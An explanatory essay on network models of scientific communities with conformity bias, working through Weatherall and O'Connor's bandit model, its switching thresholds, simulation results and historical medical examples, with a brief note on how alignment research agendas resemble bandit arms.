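# Conformity bias in network models of science, and how well it fits alignment research

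## Background: modelling a scientific community as a network

Network models of science are computer simulations in which artificial scientists choose between options, observe the results, and share them with the colleagues they are linked to. Philosophers and economists use them to study how a community comes to adopt or reject an idea. Some of the models add conformity bias, a preference, independent of the evidence, for acting or speaking as one's colleagues do. These models are meant to explain how a community can have good evidence for the better of two options and still not choose it.

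*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) introduces the puzzle with two cases from medicine. In 1846, Ignaz Semmelweis took a post at the first obstetrical clinic of the Vienna General Hospital. About 10% of its patients were dying of childbed fever, compared with 3–4% in the clinic next door, where midwives trained. In March 1847 he guessed that student doctors were carrying something from corpses to the women, and he made the students wash their hands. Deaths fell steeply, but other physicians rejected the practice after he published. More than a century earlier, Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had tried to bring variolation to England from Turkey. The procedure involves putting pus from a smallpox infection into a small scratch, which usually causes a mild case and then immunity. English physicians resisted it. Even her own physician, Charles Maitland, who had overseen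 the procedure on her son and knew that it worked, was reluctant to perform it in front of British colleagues.

Maitland believed the new idea, but Semmelweis's colleagues may simply not have believed his, because it fitted badly with their theories of disease and they took offence at the suggestion that their hands were dirty. This difference matters for the models, though Weatherall and O'Connor concede that nobody can know whether a wish to conform drove either episode.

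### Agents, links and the two-armed bandit

An agent-based model is a program in which many simulated individuals (agents) interact, each following rules for deciding and learning. Social scientists developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s to study segregation and cooperation. Philosophers of science took it up in the 2000s, mostly in a very abstract form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023). Such a model can show that certain individual habits are enough to produce a certain group outcome, but historical research or data is needed to establish whether they did so in a real case.

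In network models of science, each agent represents a scientist. Two agents are neighbours if there is a link between them, which means that each sees the other's results. The modeller chooses the shape of the network. In a cycle, the agents form a ring and each has two neighbours. A wheel is a ring plus one agent in the middle who is linked to all the others. In a complete network, every agent is linked to every other agent.

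The agents face a two-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. Arm A pays off with probability 0.5. Arm B pays off slightly more often, say with probability 0.55, but the agents do not know this. An arm can stand for a treatment, a laboratory method or a theory to work on, and a payoff can stand for a patient who survives or an experiment that succeeds. In each round, every agent picks the arm it thinks is better, pulls it a fixed number of times, and revises its beliefs using its own results and its neighbours'. No agent tries an arm just to learn about it, so an agent that prefers A gets evidence about B only from neighbours who are trying it.

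When the difference is this small, results are often misleading. In five pulls, an arm with a true success rate of 0.55 gives two or fewer successes about 41% of the time.

### Credences and how they change

A credence is a degree of belief. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, an agent's credence about an arm is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1 that is high where the agent thinks the true rate probably lies. Two numbers set the curve's shape, roughly the successes and failures the agent has on record. The agent's estimate of the success rate is the mean of the distribution, which is the first number divided by the sum of the two. The agent revises its credence by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in light of evidence. If *n* trials bring *s* successes, the agent adds *s* to the first number and *n* − *s* to the second.

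An agent that starts with Beta(2,2) for arm B has a mean credence of 2/4, or 0.5. If it pulls B five times and gets four successes and one failure, its credence becomes Beta(6,3), with a mean of 6/9, about 0.67. An agent that started with Beta(20,20) would also have a mean of 0.5, but the same five trials would move it only to Beta(24,21), with a mean of 0.53. The larger the starting numbers, the less new evidence changes an agent's credence. Weatherall and O'Connor draw the starting numbers at random between 0 and 4, so their agents begin with little evidence and change their minds easily.

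Agents give their neighbours' results the same weight as their own, so a group can settle on the worse option even if no agent makes a mistake. Suppose three agents, each linked to the other two, start with Beta(2,2) for B, pull it five times each, and get five successes in the fifteen pulls. Each now has Beta(7,12), with a mean of 0.37. If B's true success rate is 0.55, results this bad or worse occur about 8% of the time. Any agent whose estimate for A is higher will switch to A. Its estimate for A then drifts towards the true value of 0.5, while its estimate for B stays at 0.37 permanently unless it or a neighbour tries B again.

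### From Bala and Goyal to Zollman

The framework comes from economics, where it was used to study how people learn from those around them when they do not know what their options are worth. In *Learning from Neighbours*, Bala and Goyal (1998) proved that all agents in a connected society, one where a chain of links leads from anyone to anyone else, get the same payoff in the long run. An agent that can watch a neighbour do better for long enough will notice and switch arms, and the same reasoning applies to each link in the chain. So if the arms differ in value, everyone ends up on the same one. Bala and Goyal call this "social conformism", a term that can be confusing because no agent in their model wants to match anyone. They draw conclusions from the results of their neighbours' choices, not from the choices themselves.

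Agents can all settle on the same arm without it being the better one. *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal, 1996), an earlier version of the paper, contains a well-known example. It uses a simpler bandit, in which agents know that one arm succeeds half the time and are unsure only whether the other is better or worse, so a credence is a single probability. Infinitely many agents stand in a line, and each sees the agents on either side as well as the same five agents, the "Royal Family". The uncertain arm is the better one, and everyone starts mildly in favour of it, so everyone tries it once.

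Suppose the unfamiliar arm's true success rate is 0.6, but the agents think it might be 0.4. The chance that all five royals fail on the first try is 0.4 to the fifth power, about 1%. Every agent in the line then sees five failures and at most three successes, from itself and its two neighbours. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the arm by 2/3 and each success multiplies them by 3/2, so even an agent that sees three successes has its odds multiplied by 4/9. If it began with a 0.65 belief that the arm was better, that belief falls to 0.45. The entire society moves to the familiar arm and stays there for good, because using that arm gives no information about the other. Without the extra links to the Royal Family, the same infinite society would find the better arm with probability 1.

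In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Zollman applied the framework to science and asked whether the same thing happens in small groups. In his opening example, four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which had a 16% chance of happening. Once all four have heard both results, the most optimistic researcher's probability falls to 0.46, and nobody tries the treatment again. If she had not heard her colleague's result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another experiment.

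Zollman then simulated cycles, wheels and complete networks of up to about a dozen agents, with 10,000 runs for each. At every size he studied, the cycle found the better arm more often than the wheel, and the wheel more often than the complete network. The complete network settled much faster than the others. He also tested every possible network of six agents. Four of the five most reliable were so sparse that removing any link would have split the group in two. In a sparse network, a run of bad results from the better arm discourages only the few agents who see it, so someone elsewhere is still trying that arm when its results improve. Good results also spread slowly because few agents see them. Philosophers now call the advantage of fewer links the Zollman effect. Stubbornness can have a similar benefit. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that extreme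 starting beliefs also keep a group exploring several options, but when information is limited as well, the group keeps exploring indefinitely and never settles.

It is doubtful how far the effect applies outside the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that fewer links help only for some values of the model's parameters. The usual historical example, research on peptic ulcers, has also been challenged. In the familiar story, the gastroenterologist Palmer reported in 1954 that he had found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 subjects, and the whole field then dropped the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori* in the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature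 of the decade before Palmer's paper and concluded that researchers had already largely given up the bacterial hypothesis. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other historical examples will be hard to find.

In the framework's baseline, agents with no wish to conform reach a consensus that is usually right. Weatherall and O'Connor ran groups of ten on random networks, with arm B succeeding with probability 0.55 and five pulls per round. In 96% of the runs, everyone ended up believing in the better arm and using it. In the other 4%, everyone believed in the worse arm and used it. No run ended any other way, because each agent always does what it believes to be best.

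### Two reasons for going along with others

Maitland did not do what he believed to be best, which the baseline model does not allow. A distinction from social psychology fits his case. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, defined normative influence as "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", and informational influence as one "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Someone who yields to normative influence wants approval, or at least to avoid ridicule, and may privately think what they thought before, whereas someone who yields to informational influence has changed their mind.

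To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard used a task from Solomon Asch in which students judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give plainly wrong answers. Each student made two series of 18 judgements. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.1 errors in the direction of the group. Those who sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button and had reason to think they were anonymous made 5.9. Other students, also behind partitions, were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, but they made 12.5 errors. Seven of these fifteen students said, without being asked, that they felt obliged to the others.

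The wrong answers carried the same information in all three conditions, so Deutsch and Gerard attributed the differences to normative influence. The groups were small, with 13 to 15 students each. Questionnaires afterwards also showed that many students behind the partitions had not realised that the others could not identify them, so the errors that remained in that condition reflect some mixture of informational influence and worry about what people would think.

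Fazelpour and Steel (2022), in *Diversity, Trust and Conformity*, apply the distinction to bandit models, where the two kinds of influence act at different steps. Informational influence acts when an agent forms its beliefs, for instance if it trusts some neighbours' reports more than others'. Normative influence acts when the agent chooses an arm, as a reward for fitting in or a penalty for standing out. Weatherall and O'Connor also build conformity into their agents' payoffs this way. An agent can then act against its own beliefs, as Maitland did.

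Deutsch and Gerard's definition of informational influence is wide enough to cover every agent in Bala and Goyal's model, since each accepts its neighbours' results as evidence. That would not normally be called a bias. The narrower kind that matters in a debate about conformity is treating a colleague's *choice* as evidence, whether or not one has seen any data behind it.

### Alignment research

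AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do, including when the systems are more capable than the people in charge of them. The field is divided into research agendas, each with its own problem, methods and measure of progress. The main agendas in 2026 are interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model that produce its behaviour; evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies; scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise work that people cannot check unaided; AI control, the study of how to limit the harm a model could do even if it were working against its overseers; and research on training methods that would give models acceptable and stable goals. Smaller groups work on the mathematical theory of agents. The agendas overlap, and many researchers work on more than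 one. Choosing an agenda resembles choosing a bandit arm in at least one respect, because the field gets results only from the agendas that somebody pursues.

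## How a preference for matching colleagues stops evidence from being gathered

Weatherall and O'Connor change only how agents in the bandit model choose an arm. An agent now considers how many neighbours it would match, as well as how often it expects the arm to succeed. Agents still learn from results in the same way and report their own results honestly.

### The payoff rule

Let *a* be the number of an agent's neighbours who chose arm A in the last round, and *b* the number who chose arm B. The agent expects these payoffs:

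Arm A: *k*(*a* − *b*) + expected success rate of A

Arm B: *k*(*b* − *a*) + expected success rate of B

An arm's expected success rate is the mean of the agent's credence about that arm. The conformity parameter *k* is the payoff the agent expects to gain for each neighbour it matches and lose for each neighbour it does not. For each arm, the agent adds the total conformity payoff to the expected success rate, then picks the arm with the larger sum. If *k* is zero, the conformity term disappears and the agent behaves as in the baseline model.

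Suppose an agent has three neighbours, two on A and one on B, and *k* is 0.02. The agent expects A to succeed 50% of the time and B 53%. Its payoff is 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52 for A and −0.02 + 0.53 = 0.51 for B, so it chooses A even though it believes B is more likely to succeed.

The agent's belief about B has not changed, because its neighbours' choices affect its payoff but not its credence. In the baseline model, the arm an agent pulls shows which one it thinks is better. With conformity, it may pull the other arm to match its neighbours, so its choice is no longer a reliable guide to its belief.

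The success rate always counts in full, however large *k* is. Weatherall and O'Connor set the rule up this way so that agents never entirely stop caring about the truth. An agent with equal numbers of neighbours on A and B always picks the arm it believes is better, because both conformity terms are then zero.

### When an agent will try the other arm

Weatherall and O'Connor do not write out the condition for switching arms, but it follows from their two formulas. An agent chooses B when B's payoff is larger than A's. Moving the conformity terms to one side and the success rates to the other gives:

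expected success rate of B − expected success rate of A > 2*k*(*a* − *b*)

The agent chooses B only if its confidence in B exceeds the right-hand side. The 2 appears because each neighbour on A counts twice, once as a reward for choosing A and once as a penalty for choosing B.

In a complete network of ten agents who are all on A, each agent has nine neighbours on A and none on B, so the hurdle is 18*k*. If B's true success rate is 0.55 and A's is 0.5, an agent that knew both rates exactly would see an advantage of 0.05 for B, which exceeds 18*k* only if *k* is below about 0.0028. So even a perfectly informed agent stays on the worse arm if matching one colleague is worth as little as about 0.3 percentage points of success rate.

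At *k* = 0.1, the hurdle is 1.8. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can believe that one arm beats the other by more than 1. Even an agent certain that B always works and A never does would still choose A. This holds in this network for any *k* above 1/18, or about 0.056. In practice the limit is lower, because agents who all use A soon learn that it succeeds about half the time. They can then believe that B is better by 0.5 at most, which is too little once *k* is above about 0.028.

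The hurdle falls quickly as colleagues move to B. For one agent in the same network of ten, it takes these values:

| Colleagues on A | Colleagues on B | Hurdle for B | *k* = 0.001 | *k* = 0.01 | *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 18*k* | 0.018 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 14*k* | 0.014 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 2 | 10*k* | 0.010 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6*k* | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 2*k* | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
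| 4 | 5 | −2*k* | −0.002 | −0.02 | −0.2 |

In the last row the hurdle is negative, so the agent will choose B even if it thinks B is slightly worse. The rule treats the two arms alike, so if everyone is on B, an agent has to believe that A is better by more than 18*k* before it will switch. A strong wish to conform therefore also protects a good practice once everyone has adopted it.

### How a group drops an option it believes in

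A small example shows how a group can get stuck. Its numbers are calculated from the formulas, not taken from Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations. Ten agents form a complete network. Seven start slightly in favour of A, with Beta(2,2) for A and Beta(2,3) for B, and the other three start with the reverse. In the first round there are no earlier choices to match, so each agent pulls its preferred arm five times. The group gets 17 successes in 35 pulls of A and 10 successes in 15 pulls of B. The result for B is good but not unusual, since an arm with a true success rate of 0.55 does at least this well about 26% of the time.

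Everyone sees all 50 results. The seven agents who started on A now put A's success rate at 0.49 and B's at 0.60. The three who started on B put A's at 0.48 and B's at 0.63. All ten believe B is better, by 0.11 or 0.16, so without conformity they would all use B in the next round.

Let *k* be 0.1. Each of the three agents on B has seven colleagues on A and two on B, so it will stay only if it thinks B is better by more than 1.0. Each of the seven on A has six colleagues on A and three on B, so it will switch only if it thinks B is better by more than 0.6. No agent's belief is close to either threshold, so all ten choose A in the second round. The threshold for choosing B then rises to 1.8, and nobody uses B again.

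From then on, the group collects 50 new results for A in every round and none for B. After a hundred rounds it has about 5,000 results for A and still only 15 for B. The agents' estimates for A settle near 0.5, but their estimates for B stay at 0.60 and 0.63 however many rounds they run, because no one is testing B.

With a weaker wish to conform, two groups with the same evidence and the same *k* can settle on different arms only because a few agents in one of them happened to be using B. At *k* = 0.01, the hurdles after the first round are 0.06 for the seven agents and 0.10 for the three. Every agent's belief clears its hurdle, so the whole group moves to B. If all ten agents had held the same beliefs but already been on A, the hurdle would have been 0.18 and nobody would have moved.

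Conformity can make a group give up B even after good results, whereas in the baseline model a group gives it up only after a run of bad ones.

In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) describes exploration in bandit problems as a kind of public good. The person who tries an unpromising option bears any loss, while the whole group benefits from what they find out, so people left to themselves may explore too little. Conformity increases the explorer's loss. In the group of ten, the first agent to try B gets 18*k* less payoff than it would by staying on A, in addition to anything it expects to lose if B turns out badly. The agents in Weatherall and O'Connor's model put no value on what their colleagues would learn, so nothing offsets this loss.

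O'Connor and Weatherall write that each doctor who decided not to try hand-washing deprived his friends and colleagues of evidence about whether it worked (*How Misinformation Can Spread Among Scientists*, Behavioral Scientist, adapted from their 2019 book). If the wish to conform is strong enough, a group will keep to the agreed action even when every member has come to believe that another is better.

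A group in this position may hold varied opinions but lacks variety in what its members do. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that if all scientists perform the same tests, they may miss what other tests would have told them. A scientist who privately doubts the usual test but runs it anyway does nothing to reduce this risk.

### The five stable outcomes

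The baseline model produces two kinds of consensus. Weatherall and O'Connor find three additional stable outcomes when agents care about matching each other.

| Outcome | What agents do | What agents believe | New results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | All use B | All think B is better | B only |
| Correct, with hidden dissent | All use B | Some think A is better | B only |
| Incorrect consensus | All use A | All think A is better | A only |
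| Incorrect, with hidden dissent | All use A | Some think B is better | A only |
| Polarization | Some connected subgroups use A, others use B | Beliefs can differ within and between subgroups | Both, but many agents see only one |

Weatherall and O'Connor call the two outcomes with hidden dissent "Correct with Disagreement" and "Incorrect with Disagreement". An observer cannot distinguish either one from consensus, because seeing ten scientists use the same method does not reveal how many of them think it is the best one.

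Hidden dissenters are not always well informed. In a complete network where everyone uses A, a dissenter's high opinion of B rests on the results that came in before the group dropped B, or perhaps only on its random starting belief. B is in fact better, but the dissenter may be right by luck. In a group that uses B, a dissenter may favor A because of a few early successes, and it will never find out that they were misleading because nobody uses A any more.

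"Stable" also needs a qualification. Weatherall and O'Connor note that results in the model always involve chance, so a misleading run can always shift agents' beliefs. But when conformity is strong, agents may change their beliefs without changing their actions. In the complete network of ten, once everyone is on A and *k* is above 1/18, no run of results, misleading or accurate, can make anyone switch.

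### How polarization lasts

Polarization needs a particular kind of network and cannot last in a ring. Suppose one half of a ring uses A and the other half uses B. An agent on the border has one neighbour on each arm, so its hurdle is zero and it uses whichever arm it believes is better. It also sees results from both arms, so in time it learns that B is better and switches. The next agent using A is then on the border and does the same, so the stretch of agents using A shrinks from both ends until none are left. Polarization does not last in a complete network either, because all agents see results from both arms and are under nearly the same pressure.

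Weatherall and O'Connor find lasting polarization in what they call a clumpy network, two complete networks joined by a single link. Suppose each has six members, with one group on A and the other on B. Most members of the A group have five neighbours, all on A, and see results only for A. The member linked to the B group has six neighbours, five on A and one on B, so she sees results for both arms and eventually learns that B is better by 0.05. Her hurdle is 8*k*, so she stays on A anyway if *k* is above about 0.006.

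Her colleagues never learn what she knows, because agents in the model share the results of their own pulls but do not pass on results they have received from others. She could give her group evidence about B only by using B herself. If she did switch, each of her five colleagues would have four neighbours on A and one on B, and their hurdle would fall from 10*k* to 6*k*. Any *k* low enough for her to switch is also low enough for them to follow once they have seen enough of her results. Whether the group adopts B therefore depends on whether she is willing to differ from her colleagues.

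In a real field, she could also forward a paper or describe the other group's results at a meeting. The model doesn't include this, so it probably makes the A group more isolated than a similar group of scientists would be.

### A subgroup that knows better

A subgroup can also stay on the worse arm even when all its members have excellent evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor describe a tightly connected subgroup that uses A, whose members are each also loosely connected to a larger population that uses B. Every member keeps seeing results for both arms, so their estimates approach the true rates and their uncertainty shrinks. They all know that B is better but keep using A because the others in the subgroup do.

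The switching condition shows why more evidence does not help them. Suppose the subgroup has five members, each linked to the other four, who are all on A, and to one outsider on B. The hurdle for each member is then 6*k*. As evidence accumulates, the advantage that members see in B settles at its true value of 0.05. If *k* is above about 0.008, the hurdle stays above 0.05 however many results arrive.

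The subgroup has plenty of evidence about B, but no member will switch first, whereas the group of ten lacked evidence because nobody was using B. If *k* is 0.02, the hurdle is 0.12. If one member used B for a single round, each of the others would then have three neighbours on A and two on B. Their hurdle would drop to 0.04, which is less than B's known advantage, and all four would switch. The first member would go back to A for one round, because it had seen most of its neighbours using A, and would then join the others on B.

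One agent trying B is not always enough to get a group unstuck. In the complete network of ten at *k* = 0.1, six agents would have to try B in the same round for them to stay with it and the other four to follow. Weatherall and O'Connor also ran a version of the model in which agents occasionally ignore conformity and choose on belief alone. Groups still got stuck in much the same way when this was rare, but they got stuck less often when it was more frequent, because a few members of a clique would sometimes try B at the same time.

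### Choices built into the model

The payoff rule counts neighbours, so agents with many connections are under more pressure to conform than agents with few. When everyone is on A, an agent in a ring has a hurdle of 4*k*, and an agent in a complete network of ten has a hurdle of 18*k*. If the rule used the share of neighbours on each arm instead, both agents would have a hurdle of 2*k*. Weatherall and O'Connor tried this and got essentially the same results after rescaling *k*. That was guaranteed in a ring or a complete network, because every agent has the same number of neighbours and dividing by that number is the same as choosing a smaller *k*. The check is more informative for irregular networks, where some agents have many more neighbours than others.

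The same links carry both evidence and social pressure, so an agent who gains a new source of results also gains another colleague to match. Weatherall and O'Connor think this is realistic for many human relationships, but they suggest studying cases where evidence and social pressure don't follow the same links, such as scientists who learn from the whole community but care only about fitting in with a small group.

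Agents also expect each neighbour to repeat its last choice, without considering what their neighbours believe or how much they care about conforming. In the example of the group that dropped B, all ten agents had seen the same 50 results, so a more thoughtful agent could have guessed that the others favoured B too. Weatherall and O'Connor left such reasoning out to keep the model simple, and because they wanted conformity to be a habit of imitation rather than a calculated forecast. Cleverer agents might still get stuck on A. An agent that knows its colleagues privately prefer B also needs to expect them to switch before it switches itself, and if each is waiting for the others, staying on A remains the best choice for everyone.

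Finally, *k* is the same for every agent and is never negative, so the model contains no contrarians, though even one could make a large difference. In the network of ten with everyone else on A, an agent with a *k* of −0.01 would use B unless it believed B was worse by more than 0.18, and its colleagues would keep seeing results for B. If the other nine had a *k* of 0.003, their hurdle without the contrarian would be 0.054, and they would stay on A even if they knew the true rates. With one colleague on B, the hurdle would be 0.042, and they would switch once they had seen enough results.

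## What the simulations found about pressure, options and network shape

The switching condition determines what one agent does, given its beliefs and its neighbours' last choices. Weatherall and O'Connor ran the model many thousands of times to estimate how often a whole group ends up on the worse arm, because that also depends on random starting beliefs and random early results.

Most of Weatherall and O'Connor's groups have ten agents. Arm A succeeds 50% of the time, while B succeeds 51%, 55%, 60% or 70% of the time. Agents pull an arm between 1 and 100 times a round, and *k* ranges from 0 to 20, although raising it above 1 made little further difference. They ran each combination of settings 1,024 times, for 10,000 rounds each. Groups usually settled in far fewer than 1,000 rounds. Cycles and some other sparse networks took much longer when B was only slightly better, and Weatherall and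 O'Connor left out results that might not have been final.

They also ran about 10,000 simulations per setting on random networks, to sample many different shapes. To build each network, they included each of the 45 possible links between ten agents with probability one half, and discarded the network if it was not all in one piece. An agent in such a network has four or five neighbours on average.

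### Stronger pressure, worse choices

On the random networks, with B succeeding 55% of the time and five pulls a round, a very weak wish to conform (*k* = 0.0005) did no visible harm. Everyone ended up using B in 96% of runs, the same as with no conformity. With a stronger wish to conform (*k* = 0.1), everyone used B in only 55% of runs and everyone used A in 44%. The remaining 1% ended in polarization.

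An agent whose five neighbours all use A has a hurdle of 10*k*. At *k* = 0.0005, the hurdle is 0.005, a tenth of B's true advantage, so the agent will switch to B once it has a reasonable number of results. At *k* = 0.1, the hurdle is 1.0, and the agent will never switch.

Hidden dissent also became common. At *k* = 0.1, all agents used the same arm in 99% of runs, but they all believed the same arm was better in only about 16%. In the other 83%, at least one agent privately preferred the arm nobody used, so inferring shared belief from shared practice would have been wrong about five times in six.

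A run falls in this category if even one agent dissents, so the figure does not show how many agents disagreed. Some disagreement is expected because agents base their estimates of an abandoned arm on so little evidence. With ten agents, it would be surprising if all the estimates fell on the same side.

### Why the choice approaches a coin toss

Weatherall and O'Connor explain the fall from 96% to 55% by considering a pure coordination game, in which agents care only about matching each other. Random starting beliefs favour neither arm, so the first choices are as likely to lean towards A as towards B. Everyone then joins whichever arm gets ahead, and the group ends up on B half the time. Raising *k* moves the model from the baseline, where evidence determines the outcome, towards this 50% chance.

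Agents at *k* = 0.1 still take success rates into account, but evidence can affect their choices only in the first few rounds, while the group is divided. An agent with three neighbours on A and two on B has a hurdle of 0.2. Suppose it starts with Beta(2,2) for both arms and sees five pulls of B. Four successes would raise its estimate for B from 0.5 to 0.67, which is not enough, but five would raise it to 0.78, which is. An arm with a success rate of 0.55 gives five successes in five pulls about 5% of the time, compared with about 3% for an arm with a rate of 0.5. Evidence strong enough to overcome the pressure is therefore rare and only slightly more likely to favour the better arm, which is probably why the simulated groups did slightly better than chance.

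It also means that most of the groups that chose B at *k* = 0.1 were lucky. With two arms, a group that ignores the evidence will be right half the time, so a success rate of 55% is little evidence that its methods work.

### More options

Weatherall and O'Connor tested this explanation by adding more arms. One arm succeeded 55% of the time and all the others 50%. If strongly conforming groups choose more or less at random, their success rate should fall to one in three, one in four and one in five as the number of arms rises, and it did:

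| Number of arms | Random choice | Groups choosing the best arm at *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 34% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 19% |

Groups with no wish to conform also did somewhat worse with more arms, but even with five they found the best one more than 88% of the time. In some of their failures, agents settled on different 50% arms and stayed there, since no evidence could show that one was better than another. This cannot happen with two unequal arms.

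The results for two arms therefore understate the harm conformity can do. Weatherall and O'Connor find the results for several arms particularly troubling because scientists often have many hypotheses to choose from. But their test is hard, because the best arm is only slightly better than the others, which are all equally good. If the arms had differed more, some groups might have avoided the worst ones even under strong pressure.

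### When one option is much better

Conformity does less harm when the gap between A's and B's success rates is large. In complete networks of ten, groups made better choices and held more accurate beliefs as B's success rate rose, and Weatherall and O'Connor found the same trend across their other networks.

This is partly because early results are less often misleading. In five pulls, an arm with a success rate of 0.7 gives two or fewer successes 16% of the time, compared with 41% for an arm with a rate of 0.55. A larger advantage can also clear a higher hurdle. Suppose an agent in a complete network of ten knows both true rates and everyone else is on A. It will switch to B only if *k* is below a certain limit, which can be calculated from the switching condition:

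| Success rate of B | Advantage over A | Agent switches if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.0028 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.0056 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.0111 |

Even the highest of these limits is low. At *k* = 0.1, no possible advantage would make this agent switch, so a better B can help only while colleagues are still divided. A better B may also make groups get stuck on A less often without reducing their total losses, because each stuck group loses more. It gives up 5 successes in every 100 pulls if B's rate is 55%, but 20 if it is 70%.

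The payoff in the formula is the payoff to the agent who chooses, so a difference that is large for patients may be small for a doctor deciding whether to go against colleagues. Weatherall and O'Connor use this to compare their two historical cases. Semmelweis's colleagues saw patients die, but were in no danger themselves if they did not wash their hands. Princess Caroline, the wife of the future George II, had two of her daughters variolated in 1722, during a smallpox outbreak in London that threatened her own family.

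O'Connor and Weatherall (2019) argue in *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science* that no amount of social pressure would protect the belief that cyanide is safe to drink, because the consequences are too severe. They contrast this with evolution, where belief or disbelief has few practical consequences for most people, so social pressure has more influence on what people say about it.

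### Network shape

With very weak conformity (*k* = 0.0005), the shape of the network made little difference, though the complete network was slightly less likely than the others to reach a correct consensus, which is the Zollman effect. At *k* = 0.1, the differences were much larger and depended mainly on the agents between a group using A and a group using B. These agents see results for both options, so the better one can spread only if they act on those results.

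For three networks of ten agents, the table shows the hurdles such an agent faces, calculated from the switching condition, and the results of Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations.

| Network | Agent between the two sides | Neighbours on A | Neighbours on B | Hurdle for B at *k* = 0.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Agent at the border | 1 | 1 | 0 | 87% all on B |
| Wheel, centre on A | Agent at the border on the rim | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 57% all on B |
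| Two cliques of five, one link | Agent with the outside link | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 25–50% polarized |

The range for the two cliques covers several settings in which *k* was large enough to produce stable polarization. In 2023, Weatherall and O'Connor replaced their two charts comparing network shapes because Keith Dyck had noticed a small error in them, but the percentages in their text did not change.

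In the cycle network, an agent in the middle of a stretch of A users has two neighbours on A and faces a hurdle of 0.4, so it rarely switches to B. An agent at the border has one neighbour on each option and can follow the evidence, so B usually spreads over time.

Two adjacent agents who start on B are enough to begin this process, since each has a neighbour who is also on B. If agents start on either arm with equal probability, nearly 90% of ten-agent rings have such a pair. Having one does not guarantee success, because a run of bad results can make both agents give up B. A lone agent on B can also get a neighbour to switch to B before giving it up.

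The **wheel** adds one agent to the centre of the cycle, linked to everyone, which removes most of the cycle's advantage. An agent at the border on the rim now has the centre as a third neighbour, besides the one on each side. The hurdle for B is 0.2 if the centre is on A, four times B's true advantage, and −0.2 if the centre is on B. The border agent therefore nearly always follows the centre, and the centre's arm spreads around the rim whether or not it is the better one.

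The centre also judges the evidence poorly. It sees everyone's results, but its nine neighbours can never split evenly, so it never chooses on the evidence alone. Its hurdle is 0.2 in favour of the majority when the rim is split five to four, and 1.8 when the rim is unanimous. The centre will tend to adopt whichever arm most of the rim started with and then pass it on to the rest. Star networks, which have a centre but no links around the rim, do badly for similar reasons in models where scientists state opinions.

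Princess Caroline had many connections and helped a better practice spread, so she might seem to be a counterexample. Weatherall and O'Connor answer that her rank let her influence others without facing the same pressure from them. Their model has no such people, because every link carries influence in both directions.

When **two cliques are joined by one link**, the agent with the outside link is outvoted by its own clique, so if *k* is high enough, each clique reaches its conclusion almost independently. This gives a rough idea of how often polarization should occur. If each clique had a 50% chance of finding B, they would disagree half the time, which is about the most to be expected. If each found B 85% of the time, they would disagree in about 25% of runs. This fits Weatherall and O'Connor's finding that polarization was more common when B was only slightly better and when agents made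 few pulls per round, since each clique was then more likely to miss B.

Polarization can also push the share of runs in which everyone chooses B, the better arm, below a half. If two cliques each tossed a coin to choose between A and B, both would choose B in only a quarter of runs. In half of the runs, only one clique would choose B, which is still better than everyone choosing A.

### Larger and more realistic networks

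Only 1% of runs on random networks ended in polarization, because few of those networks contained separate cliques. Many real social networks are "small worlds", in which most links are local but a few long-distance ones connect everybody in a small number of steps. To imitate them, Weatherall and O'Connor arranged 50 agents in a ring, linked each to its nearest neighbours, and then moved between 5% and 20% of the links to random places. They found high levels of polarization, especially when agents had fewer neighbours (the average ranged from 4 to 16). Runs of 100,000 rounds gave the same proportions as runs of 10,000.

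Weatherall and O'Connor attribute the difference to the cliques that sparser networks contain. The switching condition suggests why rewiring matters too. In a regular ring where each agent is linked to two agents on each side, an agent at the border between A and B has two neighbours on each arm and can follow the evidence, as in the simple cycle. Moving one link can leave it with three neighbours on A and two on B. At *k* = 0.1 this creates a hurdle of 0.2, and B stops spreading there. When agents have 16 neighbours, each is linked to about a third of the group, which makes separate local majorities less likely.

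In their 2019 chapter, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that more connections between cliques should reduce this kind of polarization because information will flow more freely. But in their model, the extra links probably help mostly by changing the balance of pressure. A member of a clique of five that uses A has four colleagues on A, so it needs four outside neighbours on B before it can choose on the evidence alone, even though good evidence could reach it through just one. Less polarization also doesn't guarantee better choices. A complete network cannot stay polarized, but at *k* = 0.1 its members can all end up on A.

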